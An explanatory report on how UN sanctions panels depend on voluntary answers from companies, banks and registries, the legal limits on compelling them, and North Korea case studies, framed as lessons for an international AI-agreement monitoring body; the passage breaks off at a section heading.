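# How UN sanctions panels depend on companies, banks and registries to answer them, and what binding information duties would give an AI monitoring body

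## What is a UN sanctions panel, and who holds the information it needs?

A United Nations sanctions panel is a small team of independent specialists who investigate breaches of sanctions imposed by the UN Security Council. The Council has fifteen members and primary responsibility for international peace and security. Its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can each veto a decision. The Council's sanctions are measures short of force, such as arms embargoes, bans on trade in certain goods, asset freezes and travel bans. They target a country, an armed group, or particular people and companies, and every UN member country (a Member State) has a legal duty to carry them out.

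UN sanctions panels do much of their work by sending letters asking for information. They cannot compel an answer, and manufacturers, shipping firms, ship registries, insurers and banks hold many of the facts the panels need. Designers of international agreements on AI study the panels because a body monitoring such an agreement would also depend on private firms for information, chiefly chip vendors, data-centre operators and cloud providers.

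### The committee and its panel

For each set of sanctions, the Council creates a sanctions committee made up of all fifteen Council members. The committee keeps the list of sanctioned people and companies, identifies violations and recommends follow-up to the Council, according to Small Arms Survey's *UN sanctions and arms embargoes*. Its members are diplomats in New York, far from the ports and border crossings where breaches happen. Kapoor (2024), in *A Primer on Subsidiary Bodies of Sanctions Committees*, traced the modern panels to the difficulty of monitoring breaches from that distance. In 1995 the Council sent a commission of inquiry to investigate breaches of its arms embargo on Rwanda, which hardly anyone had enforced until then. In March 2000 a panel on Angola published a report that named private companies and sitting heads of state, and panels on Sierra Leone, Liberia and Somalia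 soon followed.

Some of these bodies have other names, such as "group of experts" or "monitoring team", but they do much the same work. The Council's 2009 resolution on North Korea, reproduced in the United Nations' *Security Council, Acting Unanimously, Condemns in Strongest Terms* (2009), provided for a typical panel. Up to seven experts would serve for an initial year to "gather, examine and analyse information" about how the sanctions were working, particularly about breaches. They also had to recommend improvements and deliver an interim and a final report. A panel's role is only advisory, so it can propose a name for the sanctions list, but the committee or the Council decides whether to add it.

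The experts are consultants rather than UN staff, usually on one-year contracts. This is meant to protect their independence, but it also means, as Kapoor noted, that they get no paid leave or medical insurance. The UN Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff, draws up a list of candidates for each panel. Any member of the committee can object to a candidate without giving a reason, and the Secretary-General then appoints those who remain.

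This can take up much of a short mandate. The experts on Yemen started work on 1 April 2025, three and a half months after the previous mandate ended, according to the UN Panel of Experts on Yemen's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2025). Their arms specialist started on 3 October, a month after the team had sent its final report to the committee. The report therefore lacked a detailed analysis of arms, even though the panel's subjects included an arms embargo.

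Most panels get their money from the UN's regular budget, and the sums are modest. For 2026, the Secretary-General asked for $2.5 million to run an eight-member panel on Iran, including three supporting posts. The General Assembly's budget advisory committee recommended against paying for the experts, citing slow progress in getting the panel started, and Russia and China wanted the figure set at zero, according to *Administrative and Budgetary Committee*, the UN's transcript of the debate in March 2026.

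### One shipment, five sets of files

A breach of a trade ban usually involves a sale, a shipment and a payment. Governments see parts of this, such as an export licence or a customs declaration. But the smuggler fills in the declaration, and the UN Panel of Experts on Yemen found cargo moving under false descriptions. The receiving government may itself be the customer. Firms keep records for their own business reasons. A manufacturer has to honour a warranty, a carrier has to know who may collect the cargo, and a bank has to credit the right account. Those records tend to be more exact than anything a panel could reconstruct from outside.

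In an invented case, a company builds a computer-controlled lathe, a machine that cuts metal precisely enough for missile parts, and sells it to a distributor abroad. The distributor resells it to a trading company, which hires a freight forwarder, a firm that arranges transport. The lathe travels by sea to a country that is not legally allowed to receive it. A year later, a photograph of a workshop there shows the lathe with a legible serial number. The panel now has the serial number and the location, but the records of how the lathe got there are held by the companies that made, sold and shipped it.

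| Who holds the record | What the files contain | What the panel learns | Where the trail may stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Serial number, sale date, first buyer, sometimes service visits | The distributor bought this lathe | The maker may know nothing of the resale |
| Freight forwarder | Booking, cargo description, ship, consignee (the party due to receive the goods) | Who was to collect the lathe, and at which port | The consignee may be a shell company |
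| Ship registry (the office that records a ship under a country's flag) | Registered owner and ownership papers | Which company owned the ship on the date of the voyage | The owner may be a company with one ship and no visible people behind it |
| Insurer | Policyholder, period of cover, declared voyage or trading area | Who ran the ship and where they told the insurer it would go | A policy for a whole year may have no entry for a single cargo |
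| Bank | Payer, payee, amount, date | Who paid for the lathe | The payer may be a front for the real buyer |

The last row often involves more than one bank. If the payer's bank and the seller's bank have no direct link, the money passes through a correspondent bank, which holds accounts for other banks and moves their cross-border payments. The correspondent sees the payment message but has probably never met the payer.

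It may be that none of the five did anything wrong or knew of a breach. The maker sold to a distributor it was allowed to sell to, and the registry recorded a ship. The breach only becomes visible when someone compares the files, and the panel has to request each one separately, often from a different country.

### The life of an information request

An information request begins with a lead, such as a Member State's report of a seizure, a photograph, a satellite image or an entry in a commercial shipping database. In July 2025 the experts on Yemen travelled to the region and inspected goods that the government had seized, including items with both civilian and military uses. They also read social media, but used material from it as evidence only when several independent or technical sources corroborated it.

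The next step is a letter, which the panel's coordinator signs and the UN Secretariat sends to a government, a company or an individual, as Kapoor described. For the lathe, the panel would first write to the maker, enclosing the photograph, to ask who bought the machine with that serial number, when and with what paperwork, and would set a date for the answer. Panels write to governments far more than the table above might suggest. The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen counted 87 official letters in its 2025 report, of which 77 went to 29 Member States and only 10 to organisations, entities and companies. One reason to write to a government is that it may have legal power over a firm on its territory, while the panel has none.

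Each letter gives a date for reply, but the deadline for the panel's own report is harder. The experts on Yemen considered no replies after 15 August 2025. Counting from 1 April, they had a little over nineteen weeks to write letters and read the answers. That is tight for a case like the lathe, because the panel has to send its questions in order. Only the maker can name the distributor, only the distributor can name the trading company and its forwarder, and the panel doesn't know which registry or insurer to write to until the forwarder names the ship. If each of these four rounds of letters takes five weeks, the panel needs twenty weeks, assuming everybody answers.

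Many recipients do not reply, and more than half of the Yemen letters had received no reply by the cut-off. The panel can then send a reminder, look for someone else who has the same information, or report what it has. A late answer may still help the next year's panel, if there is one, though Kapoor found that panels do not pass on their files systematically.

Before a panel names a firm or a person in its report, it should give them an opportunity to reply. Panels send information requests to gather facts, but at this later stage the panel presents its findings to the people concerned and asks for their response. A bank that ignored an information request may still be sent the findings. The experts on Yemen explained in their account of their methods that merely being named in a public report can do harm, and they offered an opportunity to reply in most of the incidents they covered. Panels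 vary in how they offer this opportunity, and Kapoor listed that inconsistency among the complaints about due process. The UN's lawyers reportedly advise panels to support each allegation with two independent, verifiable sources, but it is unclear how consistently panels do so.

The report then goes to the sanctions committee. The Yemen report reached the committee on 3 September 2025, the members discussed it on 3 October, and the UN issued it as a public document dated 17 October. About two months passed between the last usable reply and publication. The committee cannot order a panel to change its text, but Council members press for changes, and the permanent members have sometimes tried to hold back reports that accused them or their partners. In 2016, Russia blocked one about a militia's mining in Darfur.

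### Which panels are at work in late 2026

A panel exists only as long as the Council renews it, usually for about a year at a time. At least seven are active in early December 2026. Most of the dates below come from Xinhua, China's state news agency.

- **Somalia.** The panel on the armed group Al-Shabaab runs to 31 December 2027, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council renews mandate of expert panel assisting Al-Shabaab Sanctions Committee* (2026).
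- **Yemen.** The Council extended this panel to 15 December 2027 and asked for it to grow from four members to six, as Xinhua's *UN Security Council reauthorizes Yemen sanctions* (2026) recorded.
- **Haiti.** The panel got thirteen months from 14 October 2026, with Russia abstaining, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council renews Haiti sanctions regime* (2026).
- **Central African Republic.** Xinhua's *UN Security Council extends sanctions against Central African Republic armed groups* (2026) gives 31 August 2027 as the end of the mandate.
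- **Democratic Republic of the Congo.** The group of experts continues to 1 August 2027, according to the United Nations' *Unanimously Adopting Resolution 2825 (2026), Security Council Extends Sanctions Regime* (2026).
- **The Taliban, Islamic State and Al-Qaida.** One monitoring team serves two committees. The Council renewed its Taliban mandate for twelve months in February, the United Nations (2026) announced.
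- **Sudan.** This panel has only until 11 January 2027. The Council has twice approved short extensions to allow more time for negotiation, and the United States wants an arms embargo on the whole country, which Sudan opposes, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council approves another technical rollover of Sudan sanctions* (2026).

Two other panels had mandates that ended during 2026, so they are working in December only if the Council renewed them again. The Libya panel's mandate ran until 15 May, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 5 June 2025 from the Secretary-General* (2025), and the South Sudan panel's ran until 1 July, according to Eastern Mirror's *UN Security Council renews sanctions against South Sudan*.

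Any permanent member can veto a panel's renewal, and Russia did so in March 2024 to the North Korea panel, one of the best known. The panel's mandate ended on 30 April 2024, after almost fifteen years, but the sanctions it had monitored stayed in force. Kapoor noted that in 2023 a dispute among the permanent members over the role of the panel's British expert had delayed its continuation. In August 2023 Russia also vetoed the renewal of the sanctions on Mali, after first proposing to dissolve the panel there.

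On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the UN's Iran sanctions panel that eleven members supported, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. The panel's mandate ran to 26 September. It had come back with the old UN sanctions, whose return France, Germany and the United Kingdom started in August 2025 through a procedure known as "snapback", which the United Nations described in its background to a later meeting. Russia argued that the Council's business with Iran's nuclear programme had ended in October 2025, so there was nothing left to monitor. The United States replied that Russia and China wanted to stifle reporting on their own activities.

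## Why can a panel not compel a company to answer?

The Security Council can give orders to governments but not to companies. In recent panel mandates it has only urged governments to help. A panel therefore has no legal power over a company, which usually has no legal duty to answer.

### From the Charter to the company

The UN Charter is a treaty among states, and its articles on carrying out Security Council decisions place duties on states, not companies. Under Article 25, members "agree to accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council". Article 41 allows the Council to choose measures short of force, such as cutting off trade or transport, and to call upon members to apply them. Article 48 adds that members must carry out the Council's decisions directly and through the international agencies they belong to.

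A UN sanction binds a company only when a state with jurisdiction over that company gives the sanction force in its own law. Suppose the Council bans the supply of machine tools to the country where the smuggled lathe turned up. The maker's government has to carry out the ban, so it makes unlicensed exports a crime. If the maker then ships a lathe there, it breaks its own country's law and may be prosecuted at home. But unless its government has also passed a law requiring companies to answer the panel, the maker can ignore the panel's letter about the lathe without committing an offence.

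Even when the sanctions list names a company, the listing is an instruction to states. A bank freezes a listed company's account because national law requires it to, and it would answer to a national regulator if it didn't.

A state can normally make demands of a company that is registered, does business or keeps records in its territory. The ship that carried the lathe might have an owner registered in one country, a manager in another and a bank in a third. The panel would then need help from three governments to fully investigate one voyage.

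Governments, at least, arguably already have a duty to answer. Article 2(5) of the Charter requires members to give the UN "every assistance in any action it takes". As Kapoor explained, panels count as subsidiary organs, which the Council may create under Article 29 to help with its work, so a panel's investigation is arguably a UN action. This reading seems fair but is of limited use to a panel, because Article 2(5) doesn't specify what a government must hand over or by when, and the Council has chosen much softer language for panels.

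### What the mandates ask for

Each numbered paragraph of a Council resolution opens with a verb that helps show whether the paragraph is binding, because Article 25 of the Charter covers only "decisions". States have a legal duty to do what the Council "decides" they shall do, but when it "urges" them to act, it is normally making a recommendation, which they can ignore without breaking the Charter.

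The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1874 (2009)*, which created the North Korea panel, contains both binding and non-binding language. In paragraph 26, the Council gave the panel the job of gathering information from states, UN bodies and "other interested parties". In paragraph 27, it urged the same groups to cooperate fully, "in particular by supplying any information at their disposal". Neither paragraph mentions companies, so they have to count as interested parties. Elsewhere, the Council decided that states with reasonable grounds to suspect a North Korean ship of carrying banned cargo must stop their nationals from supplying it with fuel. A government that let a firm refuel such a ship would be in breach. If the firm then refused to tell the panel about the sale, neither the firm nor its government would have broken paragraph 27.

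The wording has hardly changed since. The table compares the earlier wording with the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2801 (2025)* on Yemen and Resolution 2819 on Libya, which the Council adopted on 14 April 2026. The Dutch treaty gazette, the Tractatenblad, reproduced the Libya text in *Handvest van de Verenigde Naties* (2026).

| Subject of the clause | North Korea, 2009 | Yemen, 2025 | Libya, 2026 |
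|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | "Decides" that the arms ban covers all arms | "Decides" to renew the asset freeze and travel ban | "Decides" to extend the measures against illicit oil exports |
| The panel's existence | "Requests" the Secretary-General to create it | "Decides" to extend it | "Decides" to extend it, to 15 August 2027 |
| Cooperation with the panel | "Urges" states, UN bodies and other interested parties | "Urges" all parties, Member States and international organisations | "Urges" states, UN bodies and other interested parties |
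| Access to people, documents and sites | No clause for the panel | "Urges" the Member States involved | "Calls upon" all parties and all states |

Under the Yemen and Libya resolutions, the panels exist by binding decision, but nobody has a clear binding duty to help them. The Yemen text is even weaker on companies because it omits the phrase "other interested parties". The Council replaced that text with Resolution 2837 on 12 November 2026, but Xinhua's summary of the new resolution mentions no new power to obtain information.

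Lawyers look beyond the verb to decide whether a resolution is binding. In a 1971 opinion on South Africa's presence in Namibia, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held that the binding effect of a resolution depends on its terms, the discussions that led to it and the Charter provisions the Council invoked. The Court treated a paragraph that began with "calls upon" as binding. On that basis, someone could argue that states have a duty to give the Libya panel access to documents. It would be much harder to argue this about "urges". Even if the argument succeeded, the duty would fall on states, and a shipping company would still owe the panel nothing directly.

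The phrase "at their disposal" may matter as much as the verb. A government already has its own customs declarations and export licences at its disposal, but it would have to obtain a manufacturer's sales ledger, and the phrase does not clearly call for that.

### Could the Council order more?

The UN Charter seems to allow a panel to compel a company to answer. Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, but it exempts enforcement measures under Chapter VII, which covers threats to peace. The Security Council adopted all three resolutions in the table under Chapter VII. Article 41 gives only examples of the measures available, so an order to collect and hand over company records could probably count as such a measure.

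The Council has already ordered states to report commercial facts. Its 2009 North Korea resolution required states to notify the sanctions committee at least five days before selling small arms to the country. It also required any state that inspected a suspect cargo to report the details promptly.

The oil rules in Resolution 2397, adopted in December 2017, went further. Paragraph 5 capped supplies of refined petroleum products to North Korea at 500,000 barrels a year. A state could allow sales under the cap only if it notified the committee every 30 days of the amounts supplied, with information about all the parties to the transactions. To send this notice, a government had to find out from its traders who sold, bought and shipped the oil. Because the notice was a condition of the exemption, selling without one breached the resolution even when the amount was under the cap.

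This is probably the closest the North Korea sanctions came to a regular information duty on firms, although the duty formally fell on governments and the notices went to the committee. Its obvious weakness was that a government reports only the sales it knows about and is willing to admit. The United States and its allies told the committee in 2018 and later that smuggled deliveries, many of them transferred between ships at sea, had taken the total over the cap. Russia and China disputed the estimates.

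The Council has also ordered particular states to cooperate with investigators. In 2009, it ordered North Korea to give the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, whatever access to people, documents and facilities the agency considers necessary. In 2005, it ordered Syria to cooperate fully with a UN commission investigating the murder of Rafik Hariri, a former prime minister of Lebanon. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it ordered all states to help one another with criminal investigations into terrorism, including by obtaining evidence.

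The strongest language here on cooperation with panels dates from 2003. *Due Process of Law in the Fact-Finding Work* (Ricart, 2008), a study of the panels on Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, notes that the Council that year demanded that "all parties and interested states" cooperate fully with a group of experts. "Demands" is stronger than "urges", but as Ricart described it, the demand did not tell governments to use their powers over companies.

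The Council has passed resolutions ordering states to report trade, to open their files to inspectors and to help each other gather evidence, but none of them requires all states to make their companies answer a panel. The Council's older sanctions resolutions may include such a requirement, but it hasn't become standard practice. The 2026 cooperation clause for Libya still follows the 2009 clause for North Korea almost word for word.

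The reason is more likely political than legal. During the talks on the 2025 Yemen resolution, some Council members proposed tighter control of goods with both civilian and military uses, and new measures to intercept ships. The Council instead asked the panel to report on both subjects by April 2026. France's delegate regretted that the final text was less ambitious, according to the United Nations record of the meeting. China still abstained. It objected that provisions on ship inspections could infringe states' "exclusive jurisdiction over their vessels", according to the news outlet South24. An order to open company files would require more of governments than a request for a report, and any permanent member could veto it.

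### Going through a government

A panel can still get a company's records by writing to the government with jurisdiction over the company. That government uses its own legal powers to obtain the records and then passes them on. For the lathe, the panel would send the serial number to the maker's government, whose export control office would demand the sales file and forward a copy.

Some governments can already compel companies to provide information. In the United Kingdom, regulations under the Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018 allow the Treasury to require information from firms to monitor compliance with financial sanctions. Refusing without a reasonable excuse is an offence, and the regulations allow officials to share what they obtain with UN bodies. In the United States, the Treasury's sanctions office can order anyone under US jurisdiction to provide complete information,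 under oath if necessary, about a transaction covered by its sanctions programmes. The United Nations Participation Act of 1945 also lets the President investigate economic relations to apply measures that the Council has called for under Article 41.

These laws allow a government to act on a panel's letter but don't oblige it to. The official who receives the letter has to decide that the matter is worth investigating, find a purpose under domestic law for demanding the information, and check that the results can be shared abroad. If the UK or US authorities are already preparing a prosecution, they may prefer not to share the file.

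The Council has sometimes encouraged governments to investigate. Its panel on the exploitation of Congo's natural resources said it had worked "without recourse to judicial authority to subpoena testimony or documents". The panel's 2002 report named about 160 people, companies and states. Ricart recounted that the Council then urged all states to conduct their own inquiries, "including as appropriate through judicial means". The panel later referred some of the companies to governments for further investigation.

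Uganda, whose forces the panel had accused of plunder, set up a judicial commission under Judge David Porter. Its government also complained that the panel relied on hearsay. In its 2005 ruling on Congo's case against Uganda, the International Court of Justice found that the Porter commission's report and the panel's reports together provided "sufficient and convincing evidence" on the looting. This is encouraging for the two-step route because the state investigating was one of the accused. But it is only one case, and a report from a public inquiry is not the same as a reply to a panel's letter.

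Going through a government also takes time. A government that needs two months to obtain a sales file uses up nearly half of the nineteen weeks that the Yemen panel had for its letters in 2025, and the file may provide only the name of the next company to ask about.

### What can stop a willing company

A company's lawyers may advise against answering a panel even when the company wants to. Much of the difficulty is that answering is voluntary. Many confidentiality rules let a firm disclose information when the law requires it, but a panel's letter is not a legal requirement.

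Banks have the strictest confidentiality rules. In Switzerland, a bank employee who deliberately reveals a client's secrets without legal authority can face up to three years in prison. Many countries also forbid a bank to reveal that it has reported a customer to the authorities as suspicious, so it may be unable to give a panel its most useful information.

The Council itself accommodates bank secrecy. Its 2026 Libya resolution encouraged banks to support an audit of the frozen assets of the Libyan Investment Authority, the country's state investment fund, while "respecting banking data confidentiality". It also encouraged banks to tell the government of the country where they are located about attempts to route payments for Libyan crude oil around the approved bank accounts, but that provision doesn't mention the panel. This version of the two-step route keeps the client's data inside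 the national system until a government decides what to do with it.

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a lawful ground for passing on personal data, such as someone's name or payment details. A legal obligation counts only if it comes from EU law or the law of an EU country. Without one, the company would have to rely on a less certain ground, such as showing that its legitimate interest in helping outweighs the person's rights. It would also have to meet separate conditions for sending the data to an international organisation. These rules need not prevent the lathe's maker from confirming the model, the sale date and the corporate buyer, but they might well lead it to black out the name of the person who signed for the delivery.

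Contracts can have a similar effect. A distributor's agreement with the maker may oblige both sides to keep prices and customers confidential, usually with an exception for disclosures the law requires. If the maker answers a panel voluntarily, the distributor could sue it for breach of contract. The maker could ask the distributor for permission first, but that would warn the distributor about the investigation.

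Finally, the answer might incriminate the company. The freight forwarder might check its files and find that an employee knew the cargo description was false. The panel can't offer immunity from prosecution or stop a prosecutor from reading its public report. The forwarder may also have no right to silence later. In the United States, for example, the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination protects individuals but not companies. Staying silent is often the cautious choice, even for a firm that broke no law but isn't sure what its files contain.

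A legal duty to answer would remove several of these problems, because it would give companies a lawful ground for sharing data and trigger the exception in the contract. Companies would still fear prosecution, and might fear it more.

### Should panels have the power?

There is a serious case for leaving panels as they are. Governments have reason to be wary of letting a handful of foreign consultants demand documents from their companies, particularly arms makers and banks. The permanent members have partners and interests in many of the conflicts that panels investigate. A demand for a company's customer list could be a genuine inquiry or a way for a rival to learn about its business.

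Due process is another concern. Ricart argued that being named in a panel's report can resemble a criminal accusation, because it damages reputations and can lead to a travel ban or frozen assets. At the time of that study, panels generally gave people little chance to respond. In the Congo case, the panel named people and companies before there was a procedure for hearing them, and the Council introduced one after criticism and threats of litigation. The panel then held meetings in Nairobi in March 2003, and 58 of the roughly 160 parties sent reactions, which the UN published. Ricart thought the panel used its final report more to defend its methods than to engage with the replies.

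A power to compel would also need a court to supervise it. When a national authority demands documents, the company can usually ask a judge to rule that the demand is too broad or covers confidential legal advice. A company facing a compulsory demand from a panel would have nowhere to challenge it. Ricart pointed out that no international institution could give a remedy even to people harmed by the panels' existing work. Letting panels compel answers without creating a court would make this problem much worse.

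However, panels without documents have to use weaker evidence, which can also be unfair to the companies they name. The Angola panel relied heavily on videotaped interviews with defectors from the rebel movement UNITA. Human Rights Watch criticised it for failing to have more than fifteen hours of the footage fully transcribed. The body that took over the Angola investigation found few documents in the diamond trade and was cautious about naming companies because it feared being misled by rumour. An invoice or a bill of lading (the carrier's receipt for a cargo) can clear a company as well as implicate it. Ricart's own remedy was better procedure, such as a fair hearing, which is compatible with panels obtaining records.

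The objections are also much weaker against a duty on governments than against a power for the panel. The Council could require every state to obtain specified records from companies in its jurisdiction when a panel asks, and to pass them on within a set time. National officials would issue the demand under national law, and no foreign expert would enter a company's offices. A company could challenge the demand before a national judge, and the state could withhold genuine military secrets if the resolution allowed it. The panel could still misread the records or treat the company unfairly in its report, so the company should have a proper opportunity to reply.

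The bigger weakness of such a duty is that the government passing on the company's information may not want the truth to come out. It may own the company or be its secret customer, and it could send an incomplete file that the panel has no way to check. Even so, a late or incomplete file would then breach a Council decision, whereas today it is only an inadequate response to a request.

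## What happens when a panel asks manufacturers, shippers, registries, insurers and banks?

Some companies send a panel their invoices and contracts, some send a polite letter with little information, and some never reply. Most of the cases in this section come from the UN Panel of Experts' *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2019), one of the fullest public records of these exchanges. This report by the North Korea panel covers the year to 1 February 2019 and reprints many of the letters and replies. The panel chose which cases to publish, so they show how an inquiry progresses or stalls, but not how common each outcome is.

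### Manufacturers

When banned goods turn up in North Korea, the panel asks the maker to identify them, hoping to find the first buyer. On 7 October 2018 a Rolls-Royce Phantom limousine appeared in public in Pyongyang, although the Security Council bans the sale of luxury cars to the country. The panel wrote to Rolls-Royce Motor Cars and its parent company, BMW, describing the car's distinguishing features (paragraphs 99 and 100). Rolls-Royce replied that it looked like a long-wheelbase model built at its Goodwood factory between August 2012 and February 2017. The company also stressed the importance of the vehicle identification number, which is unique to each car. The panel had photographs but apparently no number, so it could not narrow the search beyond those four and a half years of production.

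Toyota gave a similar answer about several Lexus LX 570s seen at a summit between the two Koreas in September 2018 (paragraph 104). It could not determine the cars' identification numbers, but said it had built that generation between January 2012 and July 2015 and could "only assume that these vehicles come from back channels". Both makers cooperated, but neither could name a buyer without knowing which car the panel meant. The panel in the lathe example would be better off, because its photograph shows a legible serial number.

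The panel also asked the governments of countries that North Korea's Mercedes limousines had visited for the cars' identification numbers. Singapore replied on 4 December 2018 that it had asked North Korean officials for the chassis and engine numbers and they had refused "due to national security reasons" (paragraph 103). Shipping records can sometimes help trace a car when its numbers are missing. The panel had already established that some of the Mercedes had travelled by container from Long Beach, California, to the Chinese port of Dalian. Its 2020 report traced two newer ones to an Italian shipping firm, according to NK News (2020).

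A manufacturer may also hold useful records from after the first sale. In September 2015 the New Zealand company Pacific Aerospace sold an aircraft to its Chinese joint-venture partner, which resold it to Freesky Aviation. Freesky told Pacific Aerospace it intended to base the aircraft in North Korea for tourism. In January 2016 the Chinese partner emailed about a spare part that hadn't arrived, making clear that the aircraft was in North Korea. A New Zealand court fined Pacific Aerospace NZ$74,805 in May 2018 for indirectly exporting parts to North Korea (paragraph 81). If a panel asks only who the first buyer was, such a manufacturer can answer truthfully without mentioning the later emails, so it would be better to ask for repair, warranty and spare-part records as well.

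Other companies answer the panel's first letter but do not answer the second. The Chinese retail chain Miniso, which had a branch in Pyongyang, told the panel in May 2018 that it had ended the contract with its North Korean partner in August 2017. It supplied documents and said that deliveries had stopped earlier still. The panel then learned that the shop was still open in July 2018 under another name, with its original Miniso interior and products from several foreign brands. It asked Miniso for more information but had received no reply by the time of its report.

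The panel made less progress when it asked the Chinese government about a supplier in Shanghai. A Member State had given the panel evidence that Kang Mun Kil twice bought pressure transducers, sensors that can be used in uranium enrichment, from Shanghai Zhen Tai Instrument Corporation. The Council had sanctioned Kang for buying nuclear equipment. The panel asked China for the company's sales of vacuum equipment, its customers, its correspondence with a Hong Kong firm that Kang used, and customs and financial records. China replied that Zhen Tai had no licence to export and had never exported anything, directly or through an agent (paragraph 65).

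The panel had documents showing two purchases, and China's denial that the seller had exported anything. That denial does not rule out a sale inside China to someone who then took the sensors abroad. A sales ledger might have settled the matter, but the panel's account of China's reply doesn't mention one. The panel then began surveying manufacturers of such equipment worldwide to learn how they screen buyers and check deliveries.

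### Freight forwarders and brokers

A forwarder's booking file can show who was due to collect a cargo, but the named recipient is sometimes another forwarder. In July 2018 the Netherlands told the panel that it had temporarily seized a consignment of vodka from Belarus, which it suspected was bound for North Korea. The shipping papers named Liaoning Danxing International Forwarding, a Chinese firm whose website advertised container transport to North Korea. The panel already suspected Danxing of shipping Mercedes limousines there, and asked it where the vodka was going.

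The panel also asked Noble House, the Georgian company that had bought the vodka, for its correspondence and payment records with Danxing and a second logistics firm at the same address. Noble House replied that the vodka was for sale in China "via the e-commerce channel", and gave the name, private email address and telephone number of someone it called its trading partner. It sent neither the correspondence nor the payment records, so the panel could not use them to check this account. The partner and both logistics firms had not replied by the time of the report (paragraphs 105 and 106).

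The German forwarder Müller + Partner came up in an investigation of OCN and T Specialist, two Singapore companies that shared a director and had products on sale in Pyongyang shops. T Specialist told the panel that it sold goods to Chinese buyers, who cleared them through customs and sent them on to North Korea. It supplied invoices for sales to two Chinese companies, both of which appeared to be freight forwarders themselves. The panel asked Müller + Partner about its role in arranging transport for the companies involved. The UN Panel of Experts recorded in annex 72 that its inquiries, which dated from December 2017, were still unanswered, so it had been waiting at least thirteen months.

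NK News described the silence as notable because Germany was chairing the sanctions committee on North Korea when the report came out. The panel's account does not explain the silence or show that the firm did anything wrong. A forwarder moving goods to China may have seen only Chinese addresses. The booking files could have helped settle whether that happened here, but the panel had no power to demand them.

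OCN did give a reason for withholding records. The panel had asked for the terms on which OCN employed Ri Ik, a North Korean who also ran a company in Pyongyang with the same name as OCN. OCN's representatives answered that Singapore's investigators had held any such documents since 6 December 2017 and that the company had no copies. But Singapore told the panel that it did not have Ri's employment contracts. OCN also said that Ri drew no salary because his work was offset against money owed to the company, while Singapore reported an annual package of between S$92,000 and S$113,000 from 2012 to 2015.

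Both statements about pay could be literally true, for instance if the package existed only on a work-permit form. But if the panel had asked only the company, it would not have known there was anything to explain. In July 2018 Singapore had charged the director of both firms with 80 sanctions offences, and with other crimes, which may also have made the firms' lawyers careful about what they sent.

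Brokers are often harder to reach than forwarders, but one broker gave the panel some of its most useful information. In April 2018 Indonesia detained the *Wise Honest*, a North Korean ship carrying 25,500 tons of coal. The $2.99 million sale contract listed the seller as a Hong Kong company that dealt in cigarette-making machinery. That company said it "had no idea where the contract came from". A South Korean company that Indonesia had identified as the recipient said it had imported no coal and had only received an offer from someone who seemed to be a local broker.

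The panel then wrote to Hamid Ali, an Indonesian coal broker. Ali said that North Korean diplomats in Jakarta had introduced him to Jong Song Ho, the head of a North Korean trading group and bank. He reported that Jong had arranged to pay $760,000, through a company called Huitong Minerals, for moving the coal between ships. Ali also named a second broker, Eko Setyatmoko, who received at least some of the money and had been in contact with the crew since the ship was detained. Setyatmoko did not reply (paragraph 36). Ali had an obvious interest in shifting blame, but he also sent documents, and the panel could check the person, payment route and sum he had named.

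A government can answer on a company's behalf and still leave out what the panel wanted. In June and November 2018 the panel wrote to the Russian company Gudzon Shipping and its affiliate, Primorye Maritime Logistics, to ask which brokers had arranged fuel transfers from the tanker *Patriot*. Neither company replied. In September the Russian government stated that Gudzon had handed the ship over to Primorye under a charter in July 2017 and was no longer involved in running it (paragraph 22). This narrowed down who was responsible for the ship, but the panel still didn't know who the brokers were.

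### The letters to the oil traders

On 11 May 2018 the panel sent letters to 24 of the biggest oil traders and refiners and gave them a month to reply, according to *UN panel asks biggest oil traders for North Korea information* (Hoffman, 2018). Two months earlier, the panel had reported that fuel was reaching North Korea through illegal transfers between ships at sea. It named the Swiss-based trader Trafigura as the first handler of some of the fuel, although Trafigura said it hadn't known where the fuel would end up.

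The panel asked the companies what they were doing to keep their fuel away from North Korean tankers. It asked whether their contracts barred ships from switching off the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts a ship's identity and position. It also asked whether buyers had to produce documents proving that the whole cargo had reached its stated destination. Much of this fuel is sold under "free-on-board" contracts, in which the seller's responsibility ends once the fuel is on the buyer's ship. A trader might therefore have no record of where its fuel went, so the panel was encouraging companies to start collecting information as well as to share it.

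Hugh Griffiths, the panel's coordinator, said that it would publish a list of the firms that failed to answer (MarineLink, *UN Seeks Traders' Help Enforcing North Korea Sanctions*). The panel's March 2019 account of the survey includes no such list and no count of replies, so it is unclear how many of the 24 firms answered. It does describe the answers (paragraphs 42 to 45). Three of the largest global traders, and a smaller number of oil traders and refiners based in Asia, had adopted some kind of clause against switching off AIS. Only one major trader had told the panel that it required full proof of delivery, and only for specific Asian deliveries. Two others had clauses restricting the destination.

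Trafigura had introduced both measures after consulting the UN. The panel took one major trader's adoption of both as evidence that companies could check their customers better at relatively low cost. It had hoped that the largest traders would set a standard for everyone else, but these answers suggest that they had only partly done so by early 2019.

The panel sent one of its letters, dated 10 May 2018, to Hin Leong, a large Singapore oil trader. The company responded but did not adopt the proof-of-delivery clause the panel suggested. On 28 October the *Yuk Tung*, a sanctioned tanker disguised as another ship, took on fuel that Hin Leong had agreed to supply to a customer. The cargo was about 57,600 barrels, worth $5.7 million.

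This time Hin Leong and its customer, Yuantai Fuel Trading, gave what the panel called "full transparency". Yuantai's financial records could be checked independently, and they supported its account of selling to Golden Luxury Corporation. Golden Luxury was registered in Belize and gave an address in Taiwan that appeared to be inside a shipyard. It had shown Yuantai papers naming a building-materials firm in the United Arab Emirates as the final customer, but nobody had verified them. The panel wrote to Golden Luxury and got no response (paragraph 10).

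Two companies had shared their records with the panel, but the trail still stopped at the third. If Hin Leong had insisted on proof of delivery, it would have had either a document for the panel to check or an early warning that something was wrong. Golden Luxury might have forged the proof, but a forgery would have given the panel another lead. In December Hin Leong told the panel that it had stopped transferring fuel between ships in the East China Sea.

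### Ship registries, owners and managers

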